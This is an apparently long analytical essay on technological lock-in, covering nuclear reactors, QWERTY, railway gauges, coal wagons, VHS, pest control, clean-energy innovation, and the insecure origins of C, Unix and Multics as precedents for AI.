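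Regulation adds another barrier. GRS points out that rules about core meltdown and the final destination of waste heat do not apply directly to gas-cooled reactors, so developers must help establish new rules before they can show that they meet them. Understanding Society estimates that certifying a new molten-salt design in America takes ten years or more. Regulators can also relax their requirements. Lyman notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required prototype tests in the 1990s but had apparently dropped that requirement by 2021. Lyman opposed the change because prototypes reveal unexpected faults. Making entry easier for new designs may therefore remove a protection they particularly need.

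Fuel is a similar obstacle. In 2021 a pilot plant in Ohio was due to produce 900 kilograms a year of the more highly enriched uranium that many new designs use, while a single small reactor could need several tonnes. Investors have little reason to expand production before customers exist, and customers hesitate without a fuel supply.

Weak demand may have mattered as much as any of these. In 1974 American forecasters expected peak electricity demand to grow by 7.6% a year, but it grew by only 2.9% a year up to 1983. Utilities cancelled plants, and by 1984 every American nuclear plant in operation or under active construction had been ordered in 1974 or earlier. When Congress's advisers recommended research on safer alternatives, nobody was buying reactors of any kind, so a better design had no market to compete in.

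### The fleet in 2025 and 2026

Light water's share is still growing. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report* (2026) counts 438 operable reactors in October 2025, of which 370 (84%) used light water. Of the 59 that had entered service in the previous ten years, 55 (93%) were pressurised-water reactors. Light water also accounted for 65 of the 70 reactors under construction (93%). The association's *Plans For New Reactors Worldwide* lists another 115 planned reactors by country but not by type. In the *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026), the association advises governments that repeating proven designs is the fastest way to expand.

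The alternatives are advancing slowly. India's sodium-cooled prototype achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026 (JAIF, 2026), more than 21 years after construction began. China's HTR-PM took about eleven years to build, and its developers estimate that its electricity costs about 20% more to generate than that of commercial pressurised-water plants. If that figure is right, the gap is fairly small for the first plant of its type, since hundreds of pressurised-water plants have been built. An early 2026 version of the *Reactor Database* listed construction of a 600 MW successor as due to begin in November 2026. China has also operated an experimental molten-salt reactor in Gansu province since 2023, but it produces only 2 MW of heat, too little to show how a commercial plant would perform.

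In the United States, the government agreed in 2020 to pay half the cost of two demonstration plants, which it wanted running by 2027. One is TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium in Wyoming, whose safety evaluation the regulator completed in December 2025. The other is X-energy's helium-cooled Xe-100, planned for a Dow chemical site in Texas. The companies applied for a construction permit in 2025. Kairos Power received a permit in 2023 for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee that combines coated-particle fuel with a molten-salt coolant. At the end of May 2026, none of these was among the world's ten most recent power-reactor construction starts, which were eight pressurised-water reactors and two Indian heavy-water reactors.

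Companies that run data centres could become customers for the new designs. They are rich, need electricity soon and are less attached to past practice than utilities. Google agreed in 2024 to buy power from future Kairos reactors, and Amazon invested in X-energy. Meta has an agreement for a site in Ohio with Oklo, which is developing small fast reactors. These companies are acting somewhat like the sponsors Liebowitz and Margolis expected to rescue a promising technology.

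So far, however, the firmest contracts have mostly supported light-water reactors. Bernardi, in *New data insights*, counts 10 gigawatts of nuclear capacity with data-centre contracts, all in the United States. Microsoft's 20-year contract will help reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Meta's will support the existing Clinton plant in Illinois. Both are light-water reactors, as are the other two closed American reactors that owners are preparing to restart. Bernardi thinks small reactors are unlikely to contribute meaningfully before the 2030s. Data-centre demand is therefore strengthening the lock-in for now, but it may also pay for the trials that could eventually weaken it.

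### Which version of the precedent survives

There is good evidence that historical events helped light water reactors win, though American access to enriched uranium favoured them from the start. It is unproven that a worse design won, since no rival has proved cheaper over a large number of plants.

The claim about safety is weakest if it refers to the competition of the 1950s and 1960s. The rivals then available at commercial scale were gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors, and neither was clearly safer overall. The small helium-cooled reactor, which has the best evidence of resistance to meltdown, was not yet ready. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment was still recommending it for research and development, and by then light water dominated a shrinking market. Lock-in probably did more to delay testing of this later design than to keep a safer one from being chosen at the start.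 Germany developed the concept behind the HTR-PM but never built it, and the first loss-of-cooling test at commercial scale did not take place until 2023.

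## Case histories of keyboards, railways, video recorders and pest control

Some well-known cases of lock-in are easier to measure than the case of nuclear reactors. Researchers can time typists on two keyboards, and railway accounts record the cost of changing gauge. Four questions apply to each case: whether chance decided the outcome, how much worse the winner was, what kept it in use, and whether anyone ever reversed the outcome.

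### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, devised the QWERTY layout in about 1872. The metal arms that carried the letters on his typewriter tended to jam when two neighbouring arms rose in quick succession. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), Sholes solved this by putting letters on neighbouring arms only if they rarely occur together in English. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would raise neighbouring arms in succession 146 times with QWERTY, but 2,358 times with the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936.

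QWERTY was therefore a good design for its first machine. But by the mid-1890s, better typewriter mechanisms were removing the need for it, just as the industry was settling on it. QWERTY had not started with a large lead. David estimates that Americans owned not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon appeared, including the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

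David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first taught on Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use. Few employers had reason to teach another layout, since a typist could take the skill to a different firm.

Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this account in 1990 and again in 1996, in Reason's *Typing Errors*. Popular histories gave great weight to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, which Frank McGurrin won on a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests and demonstrations. In February 1889, for example, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Rival keyboards evidently had chances to compete. However, Puffert points out that David's argument depends on who taught typing, not on who won contests.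 Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers could have offered lessons on other layouts, but they give no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered.

Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism of the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard is much stronger. David had cited a US Navy trial from the 1940s in which the Navy recovered the cost of retraining typists on it within ten days. The 14 typists who switched to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who had more training on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the Navy's report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests, by itself, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard,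 apparently ran the trial himself.

Earle Strong ran a more careful trial for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that switching would never pay for itself. The sample was small, but two later studies found similar retraining times. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours. In Oregon in 1978, typists had reached at most 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours.

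Estimates of Dvorak's advantage for a fully trained typist are also modest. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put it at 2 to 6%, while Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics whom Puffert consulted, puts it at about 10%. If the gain is 5% and retraining takes 100 hours, someone who types for two hours a day would save just under six minutes a day and need more than 1,000 working days to make up the retraining time.

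This arithmetic helps explain why QWERTY has survived even though typists no longer need to coordinate on a layout. Windows and the main phone systems now offer Dvorak layouts, so users can switch without persuading an employer or a typing school, but most don't, according to the BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?*. Galbraith and Kay take this as evidence that QWERTY's survival is not path dependent at all, but it is stronger evidence that switching has little benefit. People still learn QWERTY first because it is on nearly every keyboard they use, which is a result of its history. It therefore remains plausible that history mattered, as David claimed, but not that it caused a large and avoidable loss.

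### Railway gauge

Chance is easier to document in railways. According to Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, the promoters of an early Ohio railway reportedly bought a locomotive built for New Jersey because they liked its whistle, then laid their track to match its gauge. That gauge, 4 feet 10 inches, later prevailed in most of Ohio. Six gauges were in wide use in North America by the 1870s. In 1865, a train starting from an average point could reach only 18% of the continent's network without meeting a different gauge.

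These differences in gauge did far more harm than the choice of one width over another. Puffert considers the standard gauge only slightly inferior to a broader one. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, reports that in the 1850s each change of gauge delayed a through shipment by a full day while workers moved the goods by hand. Railways later used steam hoists to lift cars onto different wheels, but they had to keep yards full of spare wheel sets, and the mismatched cars had to run slowly.

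As long-distance trade grew, railways merged or cooperated, and the accessible share of the network rose to 68% in 1885 and 90% in 1890. The last large exception was the South, where most track was 5 feet wide. No Southern railway could gain much by converting alone, because even a line on the region's border would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other.

The Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that fixed freight rates and included most of the region's major carriers, solved the problem. Its railways agreed on a date, and over 36 hours from 31 May 1886 their crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. Gross estimates the total cost at at least $1.2 million, or a little over $90 a mile. One railway spent about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks in gauge, so the work would have paid for itself in less than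 two years.

On the shortest routes that Gross studied, rail freight rose by about 50% and steamship freight fell by about 30%. But the cartel did not lower its rates, and total shipments grew no faster than on long routes, where the gauge mattered less. The conversion thus supports Liebowitz and Margolis's view that firms will correct a costly mistake if they can keep the gain. It also required a degree of collusion that Congress made illegal four years later.

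Elsewhere, different gauges have survived. Spain's gauge still differs from France's, and Puffert reports an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion, which has so far ruled out a change. Australia and Argentina each have three regional standards. In these places, separate networks had grown large before the value of a common gauge became clear. Successful conversions have made railways compatible but have not improved on the original choice of width. Every country that has settled on a single gauge has settled on one of the earliest gauges.

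### Britain's coal wagons

British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century. The economist Thorstein Veblen ridiculed them in 1915, but Van Vleck defended them in *Delivering coal by road and rail in Britain* (1997), arguing that they could take small loads close to the customer and so reduce expensive road delivery. Peter Scott rejected this in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* and later work, finding that few customers benefited from small deliveries and that the wagons had outdated brakes and were in poor condition.

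Puffert cites Scott's estimates that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs in Britain by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. Van Vleck estimated smaller savings, largely because of the assumption that wagon ownership and regulations would stay the same.

Ownership was the main obstacle. *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (Scott, 2001) explains that the wagons belonged to many different owners and that tracks and terminals had been built around them. Railways would save little until a large share of the old wagons had gone. The railways also had to carry privately owned wagons at set rates, however old, or compensate the owners. An investment that would have paid well for the country was therefore unprofitable for the railways. In an earlier comment, Scott concluded that the sunk costs of existing wagons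 and infrastructure outweighed the savings. That is hard to reconcile with a 24% return unless he was referring to the railways' own accounts.

Chance had little to do with this outcome. Colliery ownership of wagons had suited both railways and collieries in the mid-nineteenth century, and the rules protecting it outlasted that situation. After the Second World War the government nationalised both industries, and modern wagons soon followed. This may be a case of remediable inefficiency, although Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the property rules earlier. A similar problem existed underground. In *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion* (Scott, 2006), Scott argues that divided ownership of coal deposits kept British mines from concentrating their workings and adopting faster haulage.

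### VHS and Betamax

JVC's VHS video format already had a strong lead over Sony's Betamax when the rental market developed. Puffert draws on a 1992 study by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that rental shops' larger stock of VHS films did help VHS, but too late to explain its win. In the popular version, Betamax had a better picture but lost because of the rental shops.

VHS gained that lead through its makers' decisions. JVC shared the format with several major competitors, and the group quickly built a large manufacturing capacity. VHS cassettes also played for longer than early Betamax cassettes, which could not hold a complete American football game. Other manufacturers and distributors then backed VHS, partly because they saw their rivals doing so. Different decisions by Sony might have changed the outcome, so history may well have mattered here.

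But no good evidence shows that the better format lost. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that Betamax was not superior for ordinary consumers, who valued playing time. Liebowitz later added that the larger VHS cassette allowed a faster tape speed, and so a better picture, for the same playing time. Rentals then helped drive Betamax off the market, and no one brought it back. When DVDs arrived, manufacturers avoided another contest by agreeing on a common format in advance.

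### Pest control

Farmers can spray chemicals on a fixed timetable, or they can use integrated pest management, which combines crop rotation, monitoring and natural enemies of pests with limited spraying. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemical control remains dominant. Much of the explanation lies in physical effects between neighbouring farms. In Puffert's summary, pesticide drifts from neighbouring fields and kills the insects that a farmer relies on to eat pests. Those insects also wander onto other farms. Integrated pest management therefore works best when all the farms in an area adopt it, and persuading everyone is harder in a large area.

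Lack of knowledge is a further barrier to integrated pest management. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (Wolff and Recke, 2000) reports that research spending on chemical control has been about five times that on biological control. A new chemical works in many places, while an integrated programme has to suit a particular crop, region and climate. The first farmers to adopt such a programme therefore earn low returns at first, while they learn. Farmers can share some of this cost, for instance if a growers' association pays scouts to monitor pests for all its members.

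Nobody in this literature has measured the total loss from chemical pest control as precisely as Scott measured the loss from coal wagons. Wolff and Recke assume that chemical control is the inferior method for farming and for society, but they also note that individual farmers do not pay for the damage pesticides do to health and the environment.

Pests have sometimes broken the lock-in. When they become resistant, farmers often spray more at first, but eventually the chemicals may no longer be worth their cost. New pests can also disrupt an established method, including integrated pest management. These opportunities to change methods may not last. International Pest Control's *History of Pest Management in Texas and the Southern United States* describes a repeated cycle since the 1880s in which growers overuse an effective new technology until the pests return.

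Farmers have occasionally acted together instead. According to Choices' *Are community based approaches to manage herbicide resistance wisdom or folly*, joint campaigns against the boll weevil in the American South and the pink bollworm in California succeeded and saved farmers money in the long run, but took considerable time and investment. Because these campaigns aimed to eradicate a pest, they show that neighbours can coordinate but don't establish that they will give up chemicals.

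### Large losses and how they ended

The size of the loss seems to depend on who could gain from a remedy. Users of keyboards and video recorders could compare the options and keep most of the benefit of a better design. The proven loss from the winning design is small for keyboards, and none has been proven for video recorders. The largest measured loss comes from the coal wagons, where one group owned the equipment and another would have received much of the saving. Pesticides may also cause a large loss, because part of the harm falls on people who do not choose the method. The wagons and pesticides are only two cases, and only the wagon loss has been measured, but both fit the earlier argument that a supplier cannot profit from preventing harm to outsiders.

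Reversing lock-in took either a shock or a decision that covered many users at once. The shock could come from outside the market, as when resistant pests made spraying unprofitable. In Ghana, according to Wolff and Recke, a bush fire destroyed cocoa plantations in 1983, and farmers who had lost their trees turned to vegetables instead of replanting. A private cartel decided for many users in the American South, and the government did so in Britain. Central control can also keep a design in place. According to Galbraith and Kay, the US Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters after its trial, but the Treasury blocked the purchase.

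### The problem of selected cases

These histories cannot show how often markets settle on a worse design, because economists chose most of them for looking like failures. David acknowledged in 1985 that the keyboard story was only an illustration and did not establish how much of the world worked that way. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999), he called keyboards and railway gauges "heuristically useful rather than proto-typical", since most technologies face more frequent disruption. Well-known cases probably exaggerate how long lock-in lasts, because few historians would study a bad standard that an industry abandoned after five years.

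The selection of cases can also hide losses from lock-in, because a better design that nobody developed leaves no case history. Researchers could test Dvorak's keyboard because Dvorak had built one.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked David to show that the losses were large, and asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not already found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David replied that this reasoning was circular because it assumes that markets correct any failure worth correcting. He also asked why sceptics should not have to prove that the losses are small.

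Neither side of the debate should be presumed right. Economists looking for striking failures made a keyboard with a disadvantage of perhaps 2 to 10% their leading example, which suggests that large losses are uncommon among consumer products whose rivals people can buy and try. It is much weaker evidence about designs that harm outsiders or whose rivals nobody has developed. To estimate how often lock-in does serious damage, researchers would need to choose a set of competing technologies before knowing which ones turned out badly.

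## Statistical studies of clean and polluting technologies

Statistical studies avoid part of this selection problem because they can cover a whole industry, including firms that backed different technologies. Energy and cars are well suited to such studies. Coal, oil and the petrol engine dominated for decades, and cleaner rivals existed but cost more at first. Much of the harm from the dominant technologies, above all through climate change, fell on people other than the buyers. Patent offices, tax authorities and energy agencies kept records throughout this period, so economists can compare what thousands of firms invented with the prices those firms faced.

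### Why research follows the leading technology

In Arthur's model, technologies improve because people adopt them. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) instead modelled technologies that improve through research. Directed technical change means that researchers choose which technology to improve, guided by profit.

The model has a clean sector and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal power. In each period, every scientist picks a sector and tries to improve one of its machines. A scientist who succeeds makes that machine better by a fixed proportion and profits from it for one period. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is:

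Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here c and d stand for clean and dirty, η is the chance that research succeeds, p is the price of the sector's output, L is its number of workers, and A is the average quality of its existing machines. The constant α is the share of income spent on machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third.

Two of these terms favour the leading sector, because a proportional improvement is worth more when the machine is already good, and a sector with more workers buys more machines. The price term favours the lagging sector, whose output is scarcer and so more expensive. The net effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily buyers can replace one sector's output with the other's. If ε is above 1, research goes to the leading sector. For example, if ε is 3 and dirty machines are twice as good as clean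 ones, clean research is only about 40% as profitable as dirty research. All the scientists then work on dirty machines, which widens the gap and makes clean research even less profitable in the next period.

This outcome does not depend on chance, because the technology that starts ahead always wins, as in Arthur's example of a better design that never gets started.

A government can reverse the process by subsidising clean research until clean machines have roughly caught up, after which scientists choose clean research without a subsidy. If ε is at least 1.5 (given α of one third) and the environment starts in good enough condition, this temporary subsidy is enough to prevent an environmental disaster. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after research has moved to clean technology, so the government has to regulate it permanently.

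Delaying the switch to clean technology means a longer period of subsidies and slow growth. In Acemoglu and colleagues' numerical example, machines improve by 2% a year in whichever sector gets the research, so each year of delay puts dirty machines another 2% ahead and adds a year of subsidised clean research to the catch-up. The economy grows slowly during the catch-up because scientists are improving machines that produce little of its output. With ε at 3, the paper's formula implies that if dirty machines start out twice as good, clean research needs 15 years to add as much output as dirty research would have added in five. It needs 25 years if dirty machines start out four times as good.

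Acemoglu and colleagues also estimate the total loss from waiting, including environmental damage. With ε at 10 and very little discounting of the future, waiting ten years is as bad as losing 8.5% of consumption in every period. They recommend combining a research subsidy with a carbon tax, because a carbon tax alone would need to be far higher to redirect research.

These results depend on the assumption that clean research gains nothing from past dirty research. If engineers could apply much of their knowledge of dirty technologies to clean ones, the gap between the two would matter less and delay would do less harm. Researchers can test this assumption with patent records.

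### What car makers' patents show

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied 3,412 firms and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. That left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents. Firms filed about a tenth as many clean patents as dirty ones each year in the 1980s, but 60% as many by 2005.

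Aghion and colleagues compared firms that faced different fuel prices at the same time, because a rise in clean patents when fuel became more expensive could have been caused by other changes in the same years. General Motors sells disproportionately in the United States and Toyota in Japan, so a rise in American fuel tax matters more to General Motors. They estimated each firm's exposure from the countries where it had sought patents between 1965 and 1985, before the period they studied. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the American fuel price would get two-thirds of the weight and the German price one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy.

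Their main estimates imply the following changes in a firm's new patents:

| A 10% increase in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price, including tax | +9.7% | −5.7% |
| The firm's own stock of clean patents | +3.1% | No clear change |
| The firm's own stock of dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents, where the firm's inventors work | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty patents, where the firm's inventors work | −1.7% | +1.5% |

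Two firms that face the same fuel price therefore tend to invent different things if one has worked mostly on engines and the other on batteries. Contrary to the assumption in the 2012 model, the table also shows that experience with engines helps somewhat with clean invention, though it helps four times as much with further work on engines.

However, the estimated advantage fades. If a firm's stock of dirty patents doubles, it files about 47% more dirty patents, which is not enough to keep the stock at its new level as old knowledge becomes obsolete. Firms also kept responding to fuel prices. This is path dependence but not lock-in, in which small incentives no longer have any effect. The statistical method could not have detected a sharp threshold like the one in Arthur's model, though, because it assumes that a given percentage rise in price always has the same proportional effect.

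Permanent differences between firms also make the influence of history hard to measure. A firm may keep patenting engines because its past work makes the next invention easier, or because it has always been good at engines. Only the first is path dependence. Aghion and colleagues tried three ways of controlling for these differences. In all three, past dirty patents predicted new ones, but the estimated increase in new dirty patents from a 10% larger stock of past ones ranged from 5.6% to 10.7%. At the top of that range, the advantage would not fade at all. They suspect that the method that gave the highest figure only partly controls for the permanent differences.

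The evidence on fuel taxes alone is weaker than the evidence on prices. In the preferred estimate, a 10% higher tax led to 4% more clean patents and 2.3% fewer dirty ones. The other two methods also showed fewer dirty patents, but no reliable increase in clean ones. Public spending on research into energy-efficient transport had no detectable effect on clean patents. It did increase patents on more efficient engines, which is where most of the money went.

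In their review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report ample evidence from other studies that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices.

Aghion and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate patenting from 2005 onward. With fuel prices unchanged, the world's stock of clean car patents would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices would bring that date forward to 2020. When they removed the effect of past patents, the gap between the stocks was smaller at constant prices, but the price rise did much less to close it. Path dependence thus delays a shift between technologies but speeds it up once it has begun.

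With data on thousands of firms, researchers can estimate how much history matters and how large an incentive would offset it. Case histories cannot provide such estimates. Historians of nuclear power can argue that the US Navy's choice of reactor mattered, but they have only one American nuclear industry to examine.

### How solar power became cheap

Patents record inventions, whether or not anyone uses them. Solar power shows what can happen when a cleaner technology also gets a market.

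In the mid-1970s, solar panels cost around $100 per watt in 2019 prices. By 2020, they cost well under 50 cents per watt. Over that period, the price fell by about 20% each time the total capacity ever produced doubled. Economists call this percentage the learning rate, but the name is misleading because laboratory research and cheaper materials also lowered the price while production was growing.

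Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik tried to separate these causes in a 2018 study of panel costs from 1980 to 2012. They found that public and private research mattered most over the whole period, and that savings from larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. They attributed about 60% of the fall in cost to policies that expanded the market, partly because the prospect of more sales led companies to do more research. The best-known of these policies is Germany's law of 2000, which guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for 20 years and charged electricity customers for it through their bills. The early panels were the most expensive to support, as in Arthur's example, where most of the subsidy goes to the first few adopters.

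This support took decades to change the world's electricity supply. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), solar power produced 256 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2015, about 1% of the world's electricity. Output grew more than tenfold, to 2,778 TWh in 2025, and has recently been doubling about every three years. The world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, nearly 61% of it in China, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

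Storage is following a similar course. Solar panels produce most of their electricity around midday, so they cannot replace a coal plant at night without batteries or some other backup. Ember reports that battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025. Batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output to other hours of the day. According to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026), the share for 2026 could be 34%.

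### Solar's share of electricity and of all energy

People who disagree about how far solar power has displaced fossil fuels are often using different totals. Solar panels supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). pv magazine reports that the share was just over 10% in the first half of 2026, up from 8.9% a year earlier.

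Solar power's share of total energy is much smaller, at about 1.7%. Its output of 2,778 TWh equals about 10 exajoules (EJ), while the Energy Institute puts the total energy supply at just over 600 EJ, 86% of it from fossil fuels.

Most of the difference arises because cars, boilers and furnaces still burn fuel directly. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that electricity makes up only around 22% of the energy that consumers use. The counting method also matters, because the total includes all the heat in coal, oil and gas but only the electricity produced from solar power. About two-thirds of primary energy is lost before it does anything useful. Until 2024 the review counted the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. If such a station turns 40% of its heat into electricity, solar power would count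 as about 25 EJ, or around 4% of the total.

The electricity share is the better measure of whether solar power can beat coal where the two compete directly. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that in 2025 renewable sources supplied more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time since 1919. Ember puts the share of renewables, including hydropower, at 33.8% and coal's at 33.0%. Solar power met three-quarters of the growth in electricity demand that year, and fossil-fuel generation fell slightly.

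The share of total energy is more relevant to the climate, and it shows how much of the old system remains. The world used record amounts of coal, oil and gas in 2025. A new technology can thus escape lock-in in its own market long before the harm from the old one begins to fall.

### Electric cars

More than a quarter of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Invention had shifted much earlier. By 2005, firms were filing 60% as many clean car patents as dirty ones. The cars on the road will change more slowly than sales, because most cars last many years. In China, petrol and diesel use has fallen for two years, but world oil consumption rose by 1.3% in 2025.

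### Why the energy record may be too encouraging

Patents are an imperfect guide to progress in reducing a harm. Aghion and colleagues cite research showing that the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while their horsepower rose by 80%. Engineers improved engines, but manufacturers used most of the gains to sell more powerful cars. Patent counts also provide little information about a design that firms abandoned before it produced any inventions worth protecting.

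Solar power is a single case, and it is well known because it succeeded. The patent study also counts hydrogen cars as clean, but few people drive them. Solar power was unusually easy to bring to market. Its electricity is the same as a coal plant's, so customers did not have to change their appliances or learn anything new. Panels are small and factories make them in huge numbers, which gave manufacturers far more chances to improve them than the builders of nuclear reactors had.

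Governments also knew what harm they wanted to reduce. They can calculate how much carbon dioxide comes from a tonne of coal or a litre of petrol and tax it accordingly, even if they disagree about how much damage it does, so the fuel taxes in the patent study worked as a rough carbon tax. Regulators have no comparable unit for the danger of an AI paradigm, and this makes solar power a weaker precedent for AI. When a harm is hard to measure, a government would have to choose which designs to support on much less evidence, and a subsidy could strengthen the wrong one.

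## How insecure designs became the foundation of computing

Insecure software, like pollution, harms people who did not make or choose it. Its danger is much harder to measure than pollution's, which makes computing a closer precedent for AI than energy is. Much of modern computing rests on three designs from the 1970s and 1980s with weaknesses that attackers still exploit: the C programming language, operating systems that give each program all of its user's permissions, and internet protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) that require no proof of who sent a message.

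### C and the missing bounds check

A program that reads text from a user first sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, to hold it. The C programming language does not check whether the text fits, so it lacks memory safety, a guarantee by a language or machine that a program can only read or write memory it was given.

An attacker can exploit this with a buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside a 100-byte buffer for a name, with one byte per character. On most computers, the buffer lies just below the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current routine ends. If the attacker sends 120 characters, the program copies them all, and the last 20 run past the end of the buffer and overwrite the return address. The attacker has chosen them so that the new address points back into the buffer, where the first 100 characters are machine instructions. When the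 routine ends, the processor jumps to those instructions and runs them with all the program's permissions.

The Internet Worm was a program that copied itself from computer to computer in 1988. It attacked a service that read its input with gets(), a C function that fills a buffer without checking the input's length (Farrow, 2019, *Musings*). In 2019, C's standard library still included gets(), with a warning never to use it.

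Dennis Ritchie developed C at Bell Labs in the early 1970s. In *The Development of the C Language* (1993), he recalls that the group's PDP-11 computer had only 24 kilobytes of memory, and that building a large language such as PL/I or Algol 68 for it seemed hopeless. An ancestor of C had stored a count of characters at the start of each piece of text. Ken Thompson, who wrote C's immediate predecessor, replaced the count with a marker at the end, partly because the count limited the length of the text and partly because it was a nuisance to maintain. A C program therefore has to search for the end of a piece of text, and C does not store a buffer's size with the buffer.

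Safer languages already existed. Tony Hoare led the design of a compiler for one of them, ALGOL 60, at a small British computer maker that delivered it in 1963. The compiler translated programs into machine instructions, which included a check that whenever a program used an item in a numbered list, the number was within bounds. Hoare (1980) recalls in *The Emperor's Old Clothes* that the company later offered to let customers switch off the checks to gain speed, but they unanimously refused because they knew how often the checks caught errors. He noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned this lesson in 1980, and added that such neglect would long have been illegal in any respectable branch of engineering.

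Bounds checks cost time and memory. In *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'* (2014), a mailing-list discussion of early Unix, a programmer who signs as Steve says they were often impractical on slow machines with at most 64 kilobytes of memory. Hoare's customers had managed with bounds checks on older machines, but Unix had to fit an operating system and its users' programs into the same small space. By the 1980s, at least, programmers could do serious systems work in a safer language. IBM wrote its mainframe internet software in Pascal, and Wheeler (2014), in *It's all K&R's fault*, reports that it had none of the known buffer problems of C programs. But Pascal's original version was limited to lists and texts of fixed size.

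C spread with Unix, whose core Bell Labs rewrote in C in 1973. This made it possible to move the system to other makers' machines, and during the 1980s C compilers appeared for nearly every kind of computer. Existing programs constrained the language almost from the start. In about 1972 Ritchie kept an awkward rule about the order of operations so that a few older programs would be easier to convert. The committee that standardised C between 1983 and 1989 had a better way of declaring functions but could not outlaw the old one. Ritchie also thought C's definition described lists so specifically that it would be hard to add operations on whole lists.

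### Programs with all their user's powers

Unix stores nine permission bits with each file, which record whether the owner, the owner's group and everyone else may read, change or run it. When a program asks for a file, the system checks which user is running the program, but not what the program is for. A game can therefore read its player's private letters. One account, the super-user, can read every file and change almost anything.

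In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) admitted that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind", and said the same was true of most systems. In one of several attacks the paper describes, a user could trick an earlier mail program, which ran with the super-user's powers, into adding a line to the password file, and then log in as super-user. Lettieri (2023), in *Notes on "On the Security of UNIX" by D. M. Ritchie*, finds most of the paper still true in some form.

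The best-known safer system was Multics, which MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began designing in 1965. They planned a large shared computer whose customers might have conflicting interests, so security was a goal from the beginning. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of its security problems, for several reasons:

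- Its programmers used PL/I, which requires a maximum length for every text and cuts off the excess.
- The hardware refused to run data as instructions.
- The stack, the region that holds return addresses, grew in the opposite direction from the usual one, so an overflow ran into unused space.

Multics was still far from secure. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had attacked it for the US Air Force in the early 1970s. They planted a hidden way in, called a trap door, on the Multics development machine at MIT, and the manufacturer, Honeywell, unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after their 1974 report. They rated the design much better than its contemporaries, but fit only for settings where all users had security clearance. For more open settings, they wanted engineers to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, a core small enough to prove correct. The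 existing code was about 54,000 lines, too long for a formal proof, according to lecture notes from UC Riverside.

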